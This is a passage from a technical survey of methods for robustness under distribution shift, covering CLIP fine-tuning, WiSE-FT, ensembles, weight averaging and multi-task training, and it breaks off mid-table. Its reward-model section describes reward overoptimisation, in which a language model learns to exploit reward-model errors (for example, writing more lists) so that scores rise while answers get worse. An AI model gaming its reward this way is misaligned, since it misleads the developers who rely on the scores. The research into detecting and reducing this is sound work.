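Zero-shot CLIP's small drop on ImageNetV2 seems to conflict with the ceiling of 1.80 points that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found. The main difference is that their models were fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists results for a large CLIP model before and after it received a linear head trained on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on five shifted sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. The drop between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 grew from 6.1 points to 9.5. The encoder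 was frozen, so the loss of robustness came entirely from the head.

Updating the encoder as well can cost more. Kumar and colleagues, whose theory predicts that fine-tuning distorts good features, compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten shifts. Fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate on familiar data (85.1% versus 82.9%) and 7 points less accurate on shifted data:

| Shifted test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
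|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (other styles of picture) | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier networks got wrong) | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| Satellite images from other continents | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| Living-17 (new kinds of animal) | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| STL (the classes of CIFAR-10 from another source) | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Entity-30 (new members of broad categories) | 60.7 | 63.2 |
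| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (CIFAR-10 test collected again) | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 |

The pattern fits the theory well. Linear probing did better on the eight larger shifts, and fine-tuning did better on the two test sets designed to copy the original. The first three rows account for almost nine-tenths of the average gap between the two methods. When the researchers used a weaker pre-trained encoder for Living-17, fine-tuning did better on the new animals too, 71% to 66%, as the theory predicts.

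Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything (LP-FT) gave the best average accuracy, 85.7% on data like the training set and 68.9% on shifted data. It took about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and on Living-17 it moved the encoder's features only about a seventeenth as far. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on the shifted data, still behind linear probing, even when the researchers used that data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, which a developer normally can't do.

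How much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning depends heavily on how developers fine-tune it. Three papers report results for the same mid-sized CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy on ImageNet-R is about 78%. Afterwards, Kumar and colleagues report 52.4%, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports 65.6%, and a table in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) gives 71.3%. Yet all three fine-tuned versions score between 81.3% and 81.7% on ImageNet itself.

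Wortsman and colleagues had already found that small changes in training settings altered robustness a great deal, and that accuracy on the target data did not show which settings were best. A random initial head may partly explain Kumar and colleagues' low figure. If so, some of the benefit of LP-FT comes from avoiding an unusually harmful way to fine-tune.

The problem persists in recent systems. Two papers from September 2026 report it. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* found that longer fine-tuning of CLIP keeps improving the fit to familiar data while accuracy on shifted data declines. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* tested models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. For two such models adapted to one set of simulated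 tasks, visual changes such as a moved camera or sensor noise lowered success rates by an average of 37.6 and 52.3 points. The paper's own method lost only 12.5 points. A control version matched this method on the original tasks, at about 82%, and the difference appeared only under the visual changes, where the control succeeded 38.2% of the time and the paper's method 69.1%.

### Interpolating between old and new weights

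Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. A developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

WiSE-FT gives the original model when α = 0 and the fine-tuned model when α = 1. The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when there is no better information. At that value, if fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, WiSE-FT uses 0.4.

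If only the head has changed, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their outputs, because the outputs are linear in the head's weights. Averaging also works when the encoder has changed, but the reason is less obvious. The average of two networks trained separately from random weights typically performs no better than an untrained network. Here, the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed this but left the exact reason open.

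WiSE-FT, which requires no extra training, improved average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. With α = 0.5, it also beat ordinary fine-tuning on six other shifts. The gains were 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife cameras, about 2 on each of two new CIFAR-10 tests, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two tests with video frames. Accuracy on familiar data never fell by more than 0.3 points.

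Later papers found limits. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) used a different kind of fine-tuning and found that a middle value of α was no longer close to the best. It suggests that the fine-tuned weights may have moved too far from the original ones for models on the path between them to stay accurate.

WiSE-FT can also fail when the starting model is poor. Morelli and colleagues applied it to the mid-sized CLIP model on wildlife photographs, where the zero-shot model scores only 11.0 on images from new cameras (on a scale of 100 that gives every species equal weight). Ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6, while WiSE-FT scored 30.8 with α = 0.5 and 33.1 with the best α, 0.8. Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points on the same task, but they used a larger CLIP model and perhaps different training settings. Interpolation is therefore a reasonable default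 only when the original model already does the task fairly well.

### Limiting how features change

The newer method by Morelli and colleagues, published in May 2026, constrains the encoder during fine-tuning instead of correcting it afterwards. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP's image features, then freeze it and fine-tune CLIP with two penalties:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ · ‖Δh − W₂Δz‖² + λ₂ · (total activation of new latents) / (number of latents)

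Here Δh is the change in a picture's features after fine-tuning, Δz is the change in its sparse code, and W₂ is the autoencoder's decoder. The first penalty discourages changes that the existing latents can't express. The second discourages using latents that were inactive for that picture in the original model. The encoder can still strengthen or weaken latents that were already active. For example, the original CLIP mistook a fire engine for a pickup truck, and the fine-tuned model corrected this by giving more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint".

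The method averaged 64.6% accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 64.4% for WiSE-FT and 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage over WiSE-FT was larger on ImageNet itself, 82.9% versus 81.7%. A much simpler penalty on ‖Δh‖², with no sparse autoencoder, reached 64.5% on the shifted sets, and the researchers call the gain over such direct penalties marginal.

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are also far smaller than the differences between papers. Morelli and colleagues took their WiSE-FT figures from the original paper, but *The Geometry of Robustness* reports an average of 61.9% for the same model and method on the same four sets, 2.5 points lower. The evidence for the sparse autoencoder is stronger on the wildlife photographs, where it scored 38.1 on new cameras and the simple penalty scored 34.7, although its own results varied by 1.6 between training runs.

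Measurements of changes inside the encoder may be more useful than the ranking. The share of original latents still in use was 19% after ordinary fine-tuning, 43% with WiSE-FT, 67% with the simple penalty and 78% with the new method. Keeping more of them made the model easier to interpret, but beyond some point it barely improved accuracy, which was nearly the same on the shifted sets for the last three methods.

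### Copying attention

Developers can also transfer a pre-trained network's attention maps instead of its weights. In a transformer that processes images, each patch of an image gathers information from other patches, and an attention map records how much it takes from each. A new network can learn to copy these maps while learning its own features from scratch. Earlier work found that a network trained this way nearly matches a fine-tuned one on familiar images but is less robust to images unlike its training data.

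*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, August 2026) reported a preregistered test of the reason, with hypotheses and stopping rules fixed before the experiments. The study used small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and compared students that copied a pre-trained network's attention with networks that inherited all its weights and were then fine-tuned. The students copied the attention almost perfectly, ending up 97 times closer to the original than the fine-tuned networks did. A failure to copy attention therefore cannot explain any lack of robustness in the students.

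Much of the gap depended on training time. The stopping rule had ended the students' training once accuracy on familiar images levelled off. When Ponnock let three students finish their planned training, the gap fell below the preregistered threshold in two of them, while their attention hardly changed. Ponnock also tested attention directly by adding a penalty that made patches attend to more varied places, and had preregistered the hypothesis that this would close the gap. The penalty moved the students' attention halfway towards that of the fine-tuned networks on this measure, but had no detectable effect on robustness.

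Ponnock defines effective robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, rather than as the distance above the usual line. As the students trained for longer, robustness rose by Ponnock's definition but fell by the usual one. The comparisons between students and fine-tuned networks are more reliable, because they gave the same result when Ponnock matched the networks for ID accuracy, and both definitions rank networks with equal ID accuracy the same way. The results are consistent with robustness depending more on features than on attention, at least in small networks copying a single teacher. An attention map that highlights the dog rather than the lawn is therefore weak evidence that the network will recognise the dog at night.

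### Computation and inherited biases

Pre-training takes a lot of computation even at modest scale. Each of the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained in 2023 took several days on eight A100 processors, and these were among the smaller CLIP models. Some of this computation can be avoided by training on fewer images. The researchers found that a selected quarter of LAION-400M, about 100 million images, gave roughly the same accuracy as a set twice that size. But they chose those images for their similarity to the test sets, so the selection may not suit other tasks.

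Most developers avoid the cost of training an encoder by downloading one that someone else has trained, so they inherit whatever it learned, often without access to the data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Bommasani and others that lists spurious features in the pre-training data among the failures that pre-training is unlikely to fix, but they don't measure how often fine-tuned models inherit these features in their own experiments. Their theorem gives a reason for concern, since fine-tuning leaves the initial weights unchanged wherever the new data do not vary. Fine-tuning on a small, carefully balanced dataset like the 64 faces can remove a bias that the pictures contradict, but it may leave a bias about something that none of them show, and a test on similar pictures would not reveal it.

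## Trials of ensembles and weight averaging

Fine-tuning produces one network, whose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can depend heavily on small training choices. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, so its accuracy depends less on any one of those choices.

In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind argued for using deep ensembles. When they gave digit classifiers pictures of letters, the ensembles were less likely than single networks to be confident in a wrong answer. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared many ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data that had shifted away from the training data. Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew, but deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

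The usual explanation was that the networks in an ensemble are diverse. Training forces them to give similar answers near the training data but leaves them free to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement should rise on unfamiliar inputs and serve as a warning to the user.

### What disagreement adds

Abe and colleagues, who showed that an ensemble's gain in Brier score equals the variance of its members' predictions, tested this explanation in 2022. They established how single networks behave using 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering 32 architectures, and 78 trained on ImageNet. They also trained ten more architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and built each ensemble from four or five networks with the same architecture.

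The ensemble members disagreed more on shifted pictures, but each member was also less certain about those pictures. When familiar and shifted pictures left the members equally uncertain on average, the members disagreed about equally on both. For example, if a daytime photograph of a half-hidden dog and a clear photograph of a dog at night both leave the members 70% confident on average, they will typically disagree as much about the first as about the second. Measuring their disagreement therefore adds little information beyond their average confidence.

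This finding about deep ensembles does not extend to all uncertainty estimates. The same paper shows that exact Bayesian inference, which weights every possible model by how well it fits the data, gives more varied predictions on unfamiliar inputs even after accounting for noise.

The researchers also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that was equally accurate. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on its newer test set. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same pictures. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar pictures and 0.76 on new ones, about as high as between two equally good ensembles.

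Abe and colleagues' other main finding was that ensembles have no effective robustness. They fall on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as single networks, and the fitted coefficients differ by at most 1%. Ensembles showed no advantage on the Brier score either, and mixing four different architectures of similar accuracy did not raise an ensemble above the line.

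Ensembles still do better than their own members. They usually gain accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, because the two tend to rise together. But Abe and colleagues found that a single network as accurate as the ensemble on familiar data would do equally well on shifted data. Such a network isn't always easy to build, and they still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a model, though it takes more computation.

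These experiments tested networks on newly collected test sets, pictures of the same classes from another source, and synthetic corruptions. On most of these shifts, plotting single networks' accuracy on the shifted data against their accuracy on the original test data gives a fairly tight line. Data like Camelyon17 show no such line, so the result for ensembles may not apply there.

### Cheaper ensembles

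If an ensemble's benefit is mostly ordinary accuracy, the computation it requires matters more. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, October 2025) compared deep ensembles with several methods that require less computation, using a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted copies.

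| Model | Ordinary photographs | Mildest corruption | Severest corruption | Average of five severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.7 | 70.4 | 32.0 | 53.5 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.2 | 73.1 | 36.0 | 57.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.5 | 70.1 | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| Single pruned network | 80.7 | 70.6 | 34.9 | 55.0 |
| Three pruned networks, merged | 81.2 | 71.7 | 36.8 | 56.5 |

The deep ensemble scored four points higher than a single network on the most severe corruptions, but its accuracy still fell by about half from the mildest corruptions to the most severe.

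To build their pruned ensemble, Hydra, Gabetni and colleagues made three copies of one pre-trained transformer, removed a third of each copy's attention heads, fine-tuned the copies separately and merged them. The merged network keeps all three sets of attention heads side by side but averages the weights of the layers between them. It took 1.07 times as long to run as a single network, while the deep ensemble took almost three times as long.

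About half of the pruned ensemble's gain on corrupted images did not come from ensembling. A single pruned and fine-tuned network was no more accurate than the original on ordinary images, but its average accuracy on corrupted ones was 1.5 points higher. Fine-tuning after pruning used randomly altered training images, which may have prepared the network for corruptions. Pruning alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because similar pruning without fine-tuning lowered a CLIP model's average accuracy from 73.7% to 60.8% in another experiment in the same paper.

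BatchEnsemble saves memory by storing one set of weights that all members share. Each member has its own short lists of multipliers for a layer's inputs and outputs:

member's weight = shared weight × input multiplier × output multiplier

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each extra network in a deep ensemble adds another million, while each extra member of a BatchEnsemble adds only 2,000 multipliers. All the BatchEnsemble members can run in one pass, but the computer must process a copy of the input for each.

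Two papers from January 2026 disagree about whether such similar members are useful. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the most severe corruptions. Accuracy was 55.8% for a single network, 54.7% for BatchEnsemble and 57.5% for a deep ensemble. The deep ensemble had a clearer advantage in calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 32 percentage points for the single network, 31 for BatchEnsemble and a still large 21 for the deep ensemble.

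Disagreement among the deep ensemble's members rose from 0.037 on ordinary pictures to 0.176 on corrupted ones, on a measure that is zero when all members make the same prediction. For BatchEnsemble, it rose from 0.002 to 0.008. Zamyatin and colleagues then trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that BatchEnsemble's members had almost identical weights and almost never gave different answers. The original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, but Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that gain came from the networks' size.

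In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion on five tabular datasets and two time series. Their BatchEnsemble generally matched a deep ensemble of ten networks while using far fewer weights, for example 7,584 instead of 46,100 for predicting income from census records. To create a shift in the tabular data, they kept cases with the most extreme values of two important features out of the training set and put them in the test set.

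The largest effect was on Californian house prices. With prices scaled between 0 and 1, the typical error of a single network rose from about 0.10 to 0.54 under the shift, while that of both kinds of ensemble reached only 0.18. On most of the other tables, the methods were close or tied.

The two ensembles seem to have reached the same error in different ways. For squared error, as for the Brier score, the members' average error equals the ensemble's error plus the variance of the members' predictions. Under the shift, this variance was 0.386 for the deep ensemble and 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. Adding the ensembles' squared error (0.18²) to each variance and taking the square root gives typical member errors of about 0.65 and 0.32. The deep ensemble's members made large errors that mostly cancelled, while BatchEnsemble's members made smaller errors, perhaps because sharing weights constrained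 them.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that weight sharing in convolutional networks makes it hard for BatchEnsemble to learn different members from images. They acknowledge that this can't explain the digit experiment, which used no convolutions. Network size may also matter, because their networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, which made each member's multipliers a much larger share of all the weights than in a ResNet-18. Until someone tests both kinds of data with networks of similar size, a developer working with images has little reason to expect BatchEnsemble to behave like a deep ensemble.

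Another way to save computation is to add one small network to a large one. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, were looking for an alternative to ensembles of fine-tuned networks, which tend to gain less than networks trained from scratch because members with the same pre-trained weights stay similar. Zhou and colleagues instead combine two networks of different designs and sizes:

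combined scores = a × large network's scores + b × small network's scores

The weights a and b are chosen on a validation set, so a poor small network can get a weight close to zero. A large network that needs 15 billion operations per picture and scores 84.1% on ImageNet can be paired, for example, with a small one that needs 1.6 billion and scores 79.7%.

They tested such pairs on ImageNetV2 and on wildlife photographs from new cameras, among other data. Accuracy consistently improved once the small network added at least 10% to the computation. Smaller additions sometimes lowered it slightly, and giving very unequal networks the same weight could lower it considerably. Even the smallest additions made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, including when the pair supplied only the confidence and the large network chose the answer. A system that passes doubtful photographs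 to a person could therefore benefit even if its accuracy stayed the same. However, if a and b are set using familiar pictures, they may not suit a shift that harms one network much more than the other.

### Graph networks

In some kinds of network, ensemble members hardly differ even when trained from scratch. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, such as roads in a traffic network or atoms in a molecule, by repeatedly combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (May 2026).

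In classification, the ensembles gave the right answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image experiments. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%. In tests with a deliberate covariate shift, errors grew but the gain stayed below 3%. The 20% figure comes from older papers that used other models and data, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

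An ensemble of graph networks did worse at predicting traffic speeds in a road network. It was so overconfident that its probabilities scored below those of a trivial model that gives every road the same average speed and spread. A Bayesian graph network beat the trivial model, so graph networks can produce useful uncertainty estimates with other methods.

Vieira and colleagues explain the agreement by smoothness. Every member learns the right answers for the labelled items. If predictions also change little between neighbours, the members have little room to disagree about the items in between. For networks that fit the labels exactly, they prove that

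total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ limits the average squared difference between neighbours' predictions. E is the least variation between neighbours that would fit the labels, and λ is small if some items are poorly connected to labelled ones. The largest gain among the number-prediction tasks, about 14%, was on a dataset where neighbours often have different answers, as this explanation would suggest.

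### Ensembles built to differ

Developers can make ensemble members use different information instead of relying on random starting weights to make them differ. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and Zamir trained eight ResNet-50 networks on different versions of the same photographs. One network received the originals, and others received versions such as greyscale, edges only, sharpened or with fine detail removed. Simple filters produce these versions, so the method needs no extra labels and takes about as much computation as a deep ensemble of eight.

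The new ensemble method and the deep ensemble had nearly the same error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 21.6% and 21.5% respectively. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error (lower is better) was 67.9 for the new method, 70.4 for the deep ensemble and 76.2 for a single network. An advantage only on corrupted photographs suggests effective robustness. Abe and colleagues did not find effective robustness when they mixed architectures, possibly because different architectures still learn similar cues from the same photographs.

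However, filters may suit these tests better than they would suit a change from day to night, which no simple filter can reverse. When the researchers applied the method to estimating surface orientation, the version without fine detail helped most against noise, and the sharpened version helped most against changes in contrast.

For tasks that need a number for every pixel, such as depth, Yeo and colleagues weighted each network's estimate by the inverse of its predicted variance, so that more certain networks counted more. If one network estimates a depth of 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another estimates 3 metres with 0.5, the weights are 100 and 4 and the result is 2.04 metres. This fails if a network predicts a low variance for a wrong estimate, which networks in their tests, including deep ensembles, often did under heavy noise. They therefore first trained each network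 to predict high uncertainty on distorted images, then tested it on other distortions.

Using different cues helped most clearly on adversarial images. Under the strongest attack, the error in predicting how light falls on a scene was 0.34 for a single network, 0.35 for a deep ensemble and 0.22 for the new method. The attack evidently misled every member of the deep ensemble.

Another option is to combine the outputs of several encoders before they reach the head. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) explains why this might help. Training does not reward keeping a feature that adds nothing on the current data, even if it would be useful on other data. Two training runs may keep different features and be equally accurate on familiar data, so their encoders together can contain more features than either one alone.

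Researchers trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, joined their feature vectors and fitted a linear head on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The head reached 46.6% accuracy, compared with 37.3% using features from a single wider network with the same number of weights. On ImageNet itself, the joined features scored 78.2% and the wider network 77.6%. Training the four networks jointly as one model gave only 41.9% on iNaturalist, so part of the gain came from training them separately.

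A smaller experiment supports the explanation. Weight decay, the penalty that removes features with little immediate use, raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier built on its features from 49.7% to 29.2%. In all of these tests, Zhang and Bottou fitted a new head with labels from the new task. The results show that the encoders contain more useful features, but an owner without labelled night photographs would still have to rely on a head fitted to daylight photographs.

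Averaging the encoders' vectors avoids the extra length that comes from joining them, but the vectors must first be aligned, because separate encoders may store the same information in different directions. If one encoder maps cats to (1, 0) and dogs to (0, 1), and another does the reverse, both animals average to (0.5, 0.5). In *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles*, Peng, Khoeini and colleagues (2024) used unlabelled pictures to learn a matrix that approximately rotates each encoder's vectors onto those of a reference encoder.

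Peng and colleagues took five encoders trained on handwritten digits and tested them on randomly coloured digits. When they aligned the encoders' vectors before averaging them, a picture's nearest neighbour showed the same digit 7% more often than with a single encoder. Averaging without alignment did worse than a single encoder. The experiment covers only small pictures of digits, and they leave tests on larger datasets such as ImageNet to future work.

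### Averaging weights

A network made by averaging weights takes no more compute to run than a single network, but averaging works only if the networks are compatible. Two separately trained networks may contain the same features in a different order. If the first unit detects ears and the second detects tails in one network, and the order is reversed in the other, averaging gives two units that each respond partly to both. Vieira and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they averaged the weights of their graph networks. The averaged network was generally worse than a single member, even though the members' predictions were nearly identical.

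Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights usually avoid this problem because their weights remain close enough for the average to work. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a fine-tuned network with those of the pre-trained network it started from. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) averages the weights of many networks fine-tuned with different settings, such as learning rates. In the "greedy" version, a developer ranks the networks by accuracy on held-out data, starts with the best and adds each of the others to the average only if that accuracy does not fall.

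With 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model, the greedy soup raised ImageNet accuracy from about 80.4% for the best single network to 81.0%, and average accuracy on five shifted sets from about 47.8% to 50.8%. Developers often train many versions anyway to find good settings, so a soup may require little extra training. According to Zhou and colleagues, soups are often about as accurate as averaging the predictions of the same fine-tuned networks, but gain less than ensembles of networks trained from scratch. Soups and ensembles also combine well. On Caltech 256, a set of everyday objects, adding a small network to a soup of fine-tuned networks improved accuracy further.

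Alexandre Ramé and colleagues analysed when averaging helps in their 2022 paper on DiWA, or diverse weight averaging. For M networks with similar weights, the expected error is approximately

bias² + variance / M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

plus a term that grows with the distance between the weights. Bias is the error the networks make on average, variance measures how much a network's prediction changes from one training run to another, and covariance measures how far the runs vary together. With a variance of 0.10 and a covariance of 0.04, averaging five networks reduces the part due to variation from 0.10 to 0.02 + 0.032 = 0.052. Using more varied training settings lowers the covariance, but it also moves the weights apart and can make the average fail.

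Averaging reduces variance but not bias. Ramé and colleagues argue that variance causes most of the error when new inputs look different from the training data, and bias causes most of it when the relation between a spurious feature and the right answer changes. If so, averaging should help with night photographs but do little for a classifier that relies on lawns. Theory predicts much the same for pre-training.

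DomainBed is a group of benchmarks in which networks train on several styles or places and are tested on another. DiWA, with up to 60 networks, reached an average accuracy of 68.0% over five datasets, compared with 63.3% for standard training. Part of the gain came from fitting the head before fine-tuning. An earlier method that averages weights from different moments of a single training run had already reached 66.9%, so most of the improvement doesn't require training dozens of networks.

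### Costs and gains

The training, memory and running requirements in this table are relative to one network of the same kind. The gains were measured on different datasets and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Training | Memory | Running cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of three | 3 full runs | 3 | Almost 3 | 3.7 points on ImageNet-C |
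| Three pruned networks, merged | 1 full run, 3 fine-tuning runs | Less than half of the deep ensemble's | 1.07 | 3.0 points on ImageNet-C, half of it without ensembling |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 run | Slightly over 1 for large layers | 1 pass, with a copy of the input for each member | None on corrupted images; similar to a deep ensemble on tables |
| Large and small network | 1 extra small network | 1 plus the small network | 1.1 to 1.2 | Modest gains in accuracy, better ranking of doubtful answers |
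| Eight networks with different cues | 8 runs | 8 | About 8 | Corruption error down from 76.2 to 67.9 |
| Four joined encoders | 4 runs | 4 | About 4 | 9.2 points on iNaturalist over one network of equal total size |
| Model soup | 72 fine-tuning runs | 1 | 1 | About 3 points on shifted versions of ImageNet |
| DiWA | Up to 60 fine-tuning runs | 1 | 1 | 4.7 points on DomainBed, partly from other changes |

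A classifier that processes millions of pictures soon uses more compute for predictions than it did for training, which favours model soups and merged networks. A deep ensemble is easier to justify when predictions are rare and mistakes have serious consequences.

### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles have a further use in training language models. A reward model is a language-model encoder with a head that gives an answer a score. Developers fit it to human judgements about which of two answers is better, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This training causes a distribution shift, because the language model starts to write answers unlike the ones that people judged. If the reward model overrates some unfamiliar kind of answer, the language model will learn to produce it. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

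In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models against this problem. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so they could measure true quality throughout. They combined the five scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. If four members score an answer 8 and one scores it 3, the average is 7, but taking the lowest gives 3.

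When the language model wrote many answers and the ensemble picked one, cautious scoring almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved final quality by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, cautious scoring always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic later that year. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar answers could give very different scores to the answers that a language model learned to write. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and they worked better when their members came from separate pre-training runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some errors remained because every member made them. For example, all members could overrate answers written as lists, and the language model learned to write more lists.

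Ensemble members with the same pre-training share errors because much of their response to unfamiliar answers comes from pre-training and survives fine-tuning. Members pre-trained separately differ more in this response, but they still learn from the same human judgements. If the people judging happened to prefer answers with lists, every member can learn to reward lists, and taking the lowest of five scores won't help when all five are too high.

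Later work has mainly reduced the computation these ensembles need. In 2024 Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models into one. A language model trained with it to write summaries won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model. In the same year, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that several heads on one shared encoder reduced overoptimisation about as well as a full ensemble. However, if the encoder represents a good answer and a bad one in the same way, every head will give them the same score, so combining the heads can't correct the error.

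## Trials of multi-task training

In multi-task training, each head predicts something different, and engineers hope that the extra tasks will improve the encoder. If the encoder represents two different inputs alike, several heads that all predict the same thing can't make up for it.

### One encoder, several losses

Each head's prediction has its own loss, and training minimises a weighted sum:

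total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

Training updates each head using only its own loss, but updates the encoder using a weighted sum of the gradients from all the tasks. The weights matter because the losses have different units. For example, if the cat-and-dog classifier also estimates depth, measuring the errors in centimetres instead of metres makes the depth loss 100 times larger. The depth loss may then dominate the encoder's training unless its weight is reduced by the same factor.

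Gradients conflict when a change to the encoder that helps one task harms another. Suppose the encoder has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 0) for classification and (−1, 1) for depth. The sum is (1, 1). A small step in the opposite direction lowers the classification loss at a rate of 2 but leaves the depth loss unchanged, because −1 + 1 = 0. A common remedy called PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes the other. The gradients become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their sum is (1, 2). The classification loss still falls at a rate of 2, and the depth loss now falls at a rate of 1. Another method, GradNorm, adjusts the weight on each task's loss during training so that no task's gradient dominates.

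### From clear days to fog and night

In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator to test whether training on extra tasks helps when conditions change. They trained networks on 5,000 frames of clear daytime driving and tested them under six other conditions: partial cloud, overcast sky, fog, rain, dawn or dusk, and night. The four tasks were semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, sky, car and so on; instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately; depth estimation; and optical flow estimation, which measures how far each point moves between two frames. They trained all 15 combinations of these tasks with the same encoder design.

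They highlight training on semantic segmentation, depth and instance segmentation together, and report that this improved performance under the new conditions by 71.6%, 42.8% and 6.3% respectively. These are relative gains over networks that learned one task from the same 5,000 frames. The table shows the underlying scores, averaged over the six new conditions.

| Task | Alone, clear day | Alone, new conditions | Three tasks, clear day | Three tasks, new conditions |
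|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (higher is better) | 69.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 42.7 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 17.8 | 49.6 | 16.0 | 34.7 |
| Instance segmentation (higher is better) | 63.9 | 34.2 | 65.0 | 36.4 |

The semantic segmentation score rose by almost 18 points. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area they cover together, averaged over classes. The 42.8% figure for depth comes from dividing the old error by the new one, and the error itself fell by 30%. Instance segmentation gained only 2.2 points.

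For semantic segmentation, adding instance segmentation alone did better still, scoring 45.1 under the new conditions. Adding depth instead gave almost the same score on clear days (75.2 versus 74.8) but only 31.9 under the new conditions. This 13-point gap is the best evidence that the benefit is more than a general rise in accuracy, because the two networks were about equally good on familiar data. Sun and colleagues suggest that instance segmentation requires more general features, because the network has to detect objects as well as outline them. The researchers report only one figure for each combination, so several training runs of each would make the comparison more convincing.

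Optical flow was the exception. Trained on flow alone, the network made an average error of 8.6 pixels under the new conditions, and every combination with other tasks raised this to between 9.1 and 10.6. On clear days the error rose from 6.0 to as much as 9.8. The researchers suspect that flow needs a different kind of encoder because it compares two frames, while the other tasks use one. Pairing flow with semantic segmentation or depth improved the other task under the new conditions, but pairing it with instance segmentation made both tasks worse.

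Sun and colleagues conclude that multi-task training only partly overcame the shift. After training on three tasks, the model still scored 43% lower on semantic segmentation under the new conditions than on clear days, and it scored only 20.5 at night.

### Weather that gave a different result

Plain multi-task training didn't help in a later experiment with synthetic bad weather. In *RobuMTL*, Shaffee and Reda (2026) added rain, snow, fog, noise or blur to everyday photographs. Their networks had to segment the objects, find the most prominent ones, outline parts of the human body and estimate which way each surface faced. The table shows the average relative change in performance on test photographs that included bad weather, compared with four separate networks whose training also included bad weather.

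| Training photographs | Four separate networks | One multi-task network |
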